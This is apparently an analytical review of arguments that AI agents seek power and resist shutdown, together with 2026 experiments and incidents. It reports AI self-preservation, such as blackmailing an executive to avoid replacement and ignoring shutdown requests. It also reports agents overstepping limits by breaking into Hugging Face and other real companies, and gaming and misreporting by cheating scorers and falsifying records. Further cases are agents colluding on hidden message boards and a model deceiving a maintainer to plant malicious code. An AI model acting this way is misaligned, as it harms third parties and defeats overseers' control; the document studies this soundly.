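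Gallow finds the same advantage in sequences of choices. In one example, Sia can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and she values only the prize she gets, today's prize is her favourite with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. Gallow also finds a bias toward actions with more predictable results and, in many decisions, a bias toward keeping her present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute this last bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

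He finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or better thinking. A preference for having more choices can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers the same choice again if she lives. Other things equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

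Gallow also argues that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both might be very unlikely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that most of Gallow's paper concerns one-off decisions, whereas they expect dangerous behaviour to involve sequences of decisions, where his results do not contradict the thesis. They are right about sequences, since an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls faces situations like the prize game far more often than one-off choices. But the roulette example also involves a sequence, and they do not address it. Defenders of the thesis have to show that survival and resources are what keep an agent's options open in the real world.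 This is easy to believe of money and computing power, which can be turned into many other things, but it depends on how the world works and does not follow from rationality alone.

### Whether moderate resources would be enough

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if:

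pr(G | X) > pr(G | Y)

Doing X promotes a goal G, relative to doing Y, if the agent is more likely to achieve G by doing X. Bostrom's claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative.

The claim that agents have reason to acquire a lot of resources and power is plausible if the alternative is to acquire none, but it is not frightening, because agents will rarely face that choice. It would be frightening if it also held when the alternative is a moderate amount, but Sharadin thinks that for a great many goals it does not. Someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as easily with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class has a reason to avoid the million.

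He also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. This account supports Bostrom's argument even less. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, acquiring a warehouse full of new equipment does not by itself increase the number of grains counted.

An agent could seek resources and power because its goal has no natural end. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that developers have strong incentives to build agents with such open-ended goals, and that extreme resources would serve many of these goals better than moderate ones. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He adds that even if having extreme resources would be better, trying to get them is harder than trying to get moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

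Whether an agent should risk trying to seize extreme resources depends heavily on its goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a task with moderate resources and would have a 99% chance with extreme ones, but would lose everything if it tried to seize them and failed. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 91%. Now suppose the agent instead values every digit of pi it computes equally, and extreme resources would let it compute a thousand times as many. If it maximises the expected number of digits, it should make the attempt whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand.

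Sharadin's argument is therefore persuasive for goals that an agent can finish, but much weaker for goals where more is always better. His test compares the chances of achieving a goal, but a goal like "as many digits as possible" can be met to a greater or lesser degree. An agent with such a goal could still care less about each further digit, which would make it more cautious.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that an agent sufficiently superior to people could take control of them easily, so the downsides for the agent would be small. This reply assumes much of premises 3 and 4, that agents will be able to act and that people will not stop them. Gallow notes that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that taking over would have little downside for a superintelligence is also assuming something about its desires. An agent that cared about people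 would find the downside enormous.

They have a stronger reply to the objection that more direct methods would be better than gathering power. People need water more urgently than exercise, but many get both. An agent that can do many things at once might pursue its goal directly while also gathering power, as long as the extra power helps a little and takes little effort to gain.

### Whether agents maximise anything

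The example of the digits assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Omohundro thought that advanced systems would come close to this, and one argument for his view is that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Starting with tea, it would pay a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee and a third to swap the coffee for tea, ending up with tea again but three pennies poorer. A capable agent would presumably avoid such losses. If avoiding them means having consistent preferences, then by a mathematical theorem the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

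The philosopher Adam Bales argues that this fails as a general argument. In *Summary*, Harris lists the three claims the argument needs: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

The second claim has a gap. One of the theorem's conditions, continuity, requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a terrible outcome for the chance of a better one. An agent that refuses every such risk, however tiny, might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. That may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, so it isn't the kind of exploitation the argument needs.

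A deeper problem with the third claim is that knowing an agent maximises expected utility helps little in predicting its behaviour unless we also know what it values. For example, an agent could maximise expected utility while valuing leaving people unharmed far more than anything else.

Defenders do not have to rely on the theorem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who expect training to produce agents that plan, reply that a planner can recognize that resources are useful without being perfectly consistent. People are good evidence for this, since they break the rules of expected utility theory in many ways and still save money and seek promotion. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely.

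This is a good reply to Bales on whether agents will pursue resources at all, but it helps less with whether they would do so without limit. People who save money or seek promotion mostly stop at some point, because they get tired, have enough or care what happens to others. If agents are inconsistent in the way people are, they may also stop. The agent in the digits example was alarming because it had only one goal and never had enough.

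### Goals that come from training

One objection to all of the calculations with random goals is that no developer picks an agent's goals at random. Gallow assumes random goals only for the sake of argument, and says that a system trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the other possible desires. In the four-state example, switching from random goals to trained ones takes the agent from going right 75% of the time to going left 60% of the time.

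Turner and colleagues raise the same point against their own result. It describes what to expect of an arbitrary reward function when we have no other information, but designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be right, but counting shuffles does not show how hard the engineering is. An agent may also learn a goal that differs from its reward function, as the one that ran past the coin did.

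Training could make an agent more or less likely to seek resources. Developers want agents that finish long tasks without help, and such tasks often require information, accounts and computing time. If training rewards an agent for obtaining whatever a task needs, the agent could develop a habit of gathering resources that randomly chosen goals would not have given it. The same training could also penalise the agent for using accounts without permission. Experiments are needed to determine which behaviour the agent learns and whether it carries over to unfamiliar situations.

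A company may run millions of copies of one model, and insofar as their goals come from training, the copies share them. A 60% chance that an agent's goal is A then means a 60% chance that all the copies have that goal, not that six in ten of them will go left. If training produces an unwanted tendency, it could appear wherever the model is in use.

Even if training gives an agent a dangerous goal, a catastrophe need not follow, because the agent may have several goals at once. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that what helps with one goal may conflict with another. The convergence arguments explain why an agent with a demanding goal and little concern for people would be dangerous, but they give no estimate of how often training would produce one.

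## Whether agents would let themselves be switched off

If the convergence arguments are right, some agents might act to prevent or delay their own shutdown. Several groups have tested this part of premise 2 on existing models.

### The shutdown problem

Most software can't resist being switched off. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, doesn't know that people could turn it off and has no means of stopping them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts it with an agent that knows about its off-switch, has a goal and can interfere with being shut down. Whether that agent shuts down depends partly on its goal.

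The shutdown problem is to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that does nothing would meet the first two requirements, so the difficulty is meeting all three at once.

In Thornley's first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. It expects a press with probability g if it leaves the button alone, with a lower probability f if it tries to prevent the press, and with a higher probability h if it tries to cause one. Thornley assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

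- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind how probability is divided between outcomes that it values equally.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, if everything else stays the same.

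Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will reliably try to cause the press. The theorem also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering and that interfering changes only the probability of a press. Interfering then shifts probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more.

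Most of the conditions are hard to give up. For example, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be safe but nearly useless. The last condition looks easiest to give up, because developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with the button.

### How strong the dislike would have to be

Suppose an agent maximises expected value, and values finishing its task at 100 and being shut down at 0. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it has a 0.5 probability of being shut down. If it interferes with the button, the probability falls to 0.1, but it loses 5 units of value by interfering.

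Leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 100 = 50

Interfering: 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85

The agent interferes. If training has given it a dislike of interfering, that dislike acts as a penalty, and only a penalty above 35 reverses the choice. More generally, the agent interferes whenever

(g − f) × V > c + p

where V is how much more it values finishing than being shut down, c is the cost of interfering and p is the penalty.

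The penalty has to grow with V. A penalty of 40 is enough in this example, but if the agent later gets a task that it values at 1,000, interfering gains it 400 and loses it 5, so only a penalty above 395 would stop it. This is one of Thornley's two reasons for thinking that a trained dislike can be at most part of the solution. The other is that the dislike may be too narrow. An agent trained not to interfere in certain ways may learn to avoid only those, and nobody understands the models well enough to check.

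Developers also cannot count on agents being deterred by what they would have to give up to prevent a shutdown. Another of Thornley's theorems implies that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to prevent a shutdown later. His example is an agent that discovers facts and would rather find 101 of them in the next period than 50 in this one. Under his assumptions, it would sacrifice the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it finding the 101. An agent less patient than this would not be very useful.

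Thornley's remaining theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom be indifferent to whether they are shut down. Suppose the fact-finder can have a short run or a long one, each yielding between zero and five facts, and that it prefers more facts when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always either prefers one of two options or values them exactly equally, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs.

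Developers could try to prevent agents from resisting shutdown by training them to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes an attempt by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose the game's length nearly at random and to collect almost as many coins as possible in whichever length they chose. Thorstad objects that this makes them worse at their job. Given two lengths, such an agent would choose the shorter game about half the time even if the longer one offered a thousand times as many coins. Whether developers should accept that loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and he thinks the case for expecting dangerous resistance is much weaker than its advocates suppose.

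### What the argument leaves out

Thorstad's point that an agent's goals may conflict applies to shutdown. A coding agent that wants to finish a program and to respect its user's wishes has one reason to keep running and another to stop, so predicting what it will do requires assumptions about all its goals and how it weighs them. In the worked example, the agent could easily value respect for the user at more than 35.

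The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to resist being switched off when carrying on would be disastrous. An agent that ignores a request to stop halfway through a spreadsheet might still stop if told that people were about to die. A catastrophe would also thwart many of the goals an agent might have, though a million deaths would thwart fewer than the existential catastrophe Thorstad has in mind.

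Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. A request can also change what an agent believes. Suppose the request persuades the agent in the worked example that carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which it values at −1,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is worse than being shut down. The agent then has no reason to interfere, even without a trained penalty for interfering.

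This works only if the agent takes the request as evidence of danger and cares about the danger. Thorstad accepts that an agent badly confused about human preferences, or indifferent to them, could still resist, but he thinks anyone who expects such agents needs to defend that assumption. That is fair, but his answer is most convincing when people know what is about to go wrong and say so. A person may well ask an agent to stop before anyone has noticed the danger, and the agent could mistake an important request for a routine interruption.

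Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) about trained agents in situations that their training didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training. By counting reward functions, much as Turner and colleagues did, they show that in some new situations most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never come across one. He is right that models carry lessons over to new cases, but they can also carry over the wrong lesson, as the agent that ran past the coin did. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how well an agent will have learned to accept shutdown.

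### Agents facing replacement in fictional companies

The best-known experiment is by Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, and is summarised in Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). The researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Explicitly instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

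Lynch and colleagues also tried a more extreme scenario, in which the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account behind Anthropic's announcement, reproduces the reasoning of one model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The model reasoned that decommissioning would end its ability to serve them, acknowledged that using the affair could count as blackmail, and decided that the stakes were high enough to justify it. As Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, the model treated its survival as a means to a goal someone had given it, and nothing in the passage suggests that it valued survival for its own sake.

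A fictional test like this can show that a model is able to find a harmful option and will sometimes take it. Researchers can also use it to compare models, or versions of one model, under the same conditions. It can't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices, because the researchers chose the situation and deliberately removed the milder options. At the time of the study, Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use.

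Kutasov and colleagues think that the Claude 4 models responded to the scenario as if it were the opening of a drama, and acted as an AI character typically would in one. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, a model misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. This explanation makes the behaviour less like a survival instinct but not necessarily less dangerous, because an agent playing a part can still send real emails if it has a real email account.

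Fictional tests can also understate the risk, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. According to Chin, Claude attempted blackmail much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test, which Thorstad describes. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems to solve. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

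Those figures come from runs in which nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

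Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave three leading models clearer instructions, explaining how to comply as well as telling them to do so, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when a survival instinct should be most visible. By contrast, Chin reports that Schlatter's group at Palisade Research had found more resistance when models learned that they would never run again. The wording of the instructions may explain why the two groups' results differ.

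Thorstad concludes that the experiment gives little reason to expect agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The experiment involved one kind of task and no serious harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He thinks the results for the other twelve may be evidence against widespread resistance.

The DeepMind result is strong evidence against the idea that these models value survival for its own sake, but weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. A model may work out that staying on would help it finish the maths and still give more weight to a clear instruction to stop. It would then still have an instrumental reason to stay on, but one outweighed by the instruction. This is reassuring for now, since people can give clear instructions. It would be much less reassuring if an agent had acquired a goal in training that it ranked above instructions.

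### Shutdown requests in recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in more realistic settings. The researchers took records of agents doing programming work, cut each record off at some point, and inserted a shutdown request. The model under test then had to respond as if the work were its own. Because an agent shouldn't obey just anyone who tells it to stop, they gave the models a way to check whether the request came from an authorised operator.

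The records came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Combining seven models, 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six kinds of request and ten interruption points gave 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply with the request in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of tests from each source.

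Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the failures. On SWE-chat, 61% of them came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the agent said that the task should come first. One model, Kimi K3, treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the two standard sets, most of the agents that failed to stop went on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for open refusals would have missed most of the failures.

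The researchers had also run the tests without any way to check the request. In a further set of 32 trials per model, they planted an unauthorised shutdown request in the data that the agent was reading, so that the right response was to keep working. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Wrongly stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
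| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models couldn't verify a request to stop, those that obeyed genuine requests most readily were also among the easiest to stop with a planted one. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't verify them and none when it could. But the version that allowed verification also explained how to stop, so clearer instructions may explain some of the improvement, as they did in the DeepMind experiment.

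These tests are less obviously artificial than the blackmail scenario. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The transcripts from the two standard sets scored 0.95 or higher.

The method still covers only part of Thornley's problem. It measures what an agent does once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The agents' goals also came from the recorded tasks, so the results provide little evidence about an agent with a misaligned goal of its own. None of the experiments described here tested an agent when obeying a shutdown request would avert a catastrophe, the case that matters most to the argument.

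### Training that reduced the misbehaviour

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. They tried several ways to fill the gap, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

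Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

A different kind of example worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the examples never showed an AI facing a dilemma of its own. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was much higher, at 19%.

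The advice also improved the model's behaviour in a broader set of automated audits. Training on scenarios like the tests did not, so it risks improving test results without solving the underlying problem. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this test. The scores for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 deserve less weight than the later ones, because Kutasov and colleagues say that both models had trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. It also tended to recognise tests, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, says this is why it scored perfectly in Anthropic's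 misalignment tests.

These results support Thorstad's view that a model can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar cases, but they also show how much its behavior depends on what it was taught. Other attempts have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs before its final stages of training. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs.

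In December 2026, seven months after the work by Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models, reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also warned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes all of these experiments harder to interpret, because they rely on written reasoning to explain why a model resisted or complied.

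An agent can score well on refusing blackmail and still go too far to complete an ordinary task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The company blames security failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

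## What agents did to real software systems in 2026

Premise 3 is that agents will be able to act through programs and devices. The evidence for programs now includes real break-ins. The most serious cases that came to light in 2026 began as cybersecurity tests, in which a developer or a government institute has an agent attack a practice target and measures how far it gets. In several of these tests, the agents attacked real organisations. These cases bear on premise 3 because they show how much the agents managed to do. The agents' reasons for attacking also bear on premise 1, because an agent that oversteps to finish a job is a different problem from one with a lasting aim of its own.

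Many of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of data, the "flag", behind a defence, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers often switch off the filters that stop public versions of a model from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the model's full ability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to capture a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in one target program, and under its instructions any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes and intended them to have no contact with each other.

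*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with its cyber filters switched off for the test.

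Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues put the share at 30–40% for ExploitGym as a whole. Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them worked out that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

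The agents soon learned to produce the correct flag for a task without solving it. But they had concluded from the benchmark's research paper that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them spent days on projects to deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and an agent could have earned full marks just by submitting the flag.

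One agent with a large budget for its task did much of the organising. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments agents gave one another. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others cheat. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

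The agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, with clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for the site. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack. About 700 took part in all. By early 12 July they had reached private databases and code repositories. OpenAI's models also compromised accounts at four other online services, according to TechSpot.

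The attack had already faded by the time Hugging Face shut it down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed they had lost access, told the others and waited for it to come back.

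OpenAI had received some warning. On 26 June, agents gained full control of an internal system that supplies them with software, and they were already leaving each other messages. Their heavy use of the system caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, switched to a fresh copy of the system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were in contact again. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not examine those events.

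### Why the agents joined in

The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help with cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Most of this is task overreach on a very large scale. The agents crossed one limit after another to pass a test, and they seem to have been interested in Hugging Face only as far as it could help them do so. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no sign of a connection. This suggests that it did not value the access for its own sake.

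Overreach does not explain why an agent would ruin its own chances so that others can cheat. Such an agent is not trying to complete its own task, or seeking reward in the simple sense of pursuing its own score. Its training may explain this. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated a request on the message board as an instruction. Nobody has established this, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

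The attack also shows how an aim can outlast the agent that formed it. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which carried on the work. Agents that arrived later joined projects already under way. A group with a shared record may be able to sustain a long and unfamiliar effort even if none of its members could do so alone. This matters for premise 1 because some doubts about it rest on the idea that an agent's habits may not stay consistent over such an effort.

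The attack shows that agents will gather credentials, internet access and control of other machines when a goal seems to call for them. It is little evidence for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek the same resources. The agents had many different target programs, but they were all trying to get a passing mark from what they expected to be the same kind of scorer, so it is not surprising that they found the same things useful.

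At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. In every case they saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a false record misleads anyone who relies on it. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

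This account's sequence of events is more reliable than its claims about why the agents acted, because the three investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models and could redact confidential information. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model had itself taken part. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may be too charitable about deception or may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

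### Claude models and the open internet

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, and Anthropic grouped these runs into three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

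All of them were capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

An earlier search had missed a set of transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe.

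| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target; took credentials and reached a database | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems; used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
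| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets; broke into one company's application | Eventually decided that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic considered the first of these the most serious in its effects, because the database held several hundred rows of a real company's data. The malicious package stayed online for about an hour before the public repository's own security system removed it. In July, Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. The models had used basic techniques and had not exploited any complex vulnerabilities. This matters for premise 3 because it suggests that an agent does not need exceptional skill to get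 into some real systems.

The Mythos 5 run includes a small example of an instrumental goal. The model needed an email address to open an account and treated a phone number as necessary to get one, so it tried several ways of obtaining money to pay for the number. These all failed, and it then found a free alternative. Anthropic's account gives no indication that it kept looking for money afterward. This fits Sharadin's picture of an agent that seeks only enough resources for its task better than Bostrom's picture of one that can always use more.

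### What the models believed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

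By September Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. In the meantime, researchers had used a better test, in which they restarted a model from partway through the recorded run, altered the evidence it saw and watched whether its behaviour changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

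In a second check, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the earlier history. The copies were much more likely to see those results as signs of a real system than the original model had been during the run. Anthropic calls the original model's failure biased reasoning, meaning that it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It calls the other problem recklessness, meaning that the model was willing to keep working on a task even when that could do harm.

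The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests it had carelessly assumed the attack was allowed. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, now looks partly like luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

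Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In some cases the model had tried to stop the task. These were therefore cases of overreach, but that label is less reassuring than it was in July, because Mythos 5 seems to have been ready to believe whatever allowed it to finish, whereas an agent that is honestly mistaken about its surroundings will stop when corrected.

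### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two simulated networks in which agents had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models, so it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. Until then, it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

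On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of the test systems. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. They then found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

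In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful programs. This persuasion matters to the argument about software because its purpose was to change a program that other people use.

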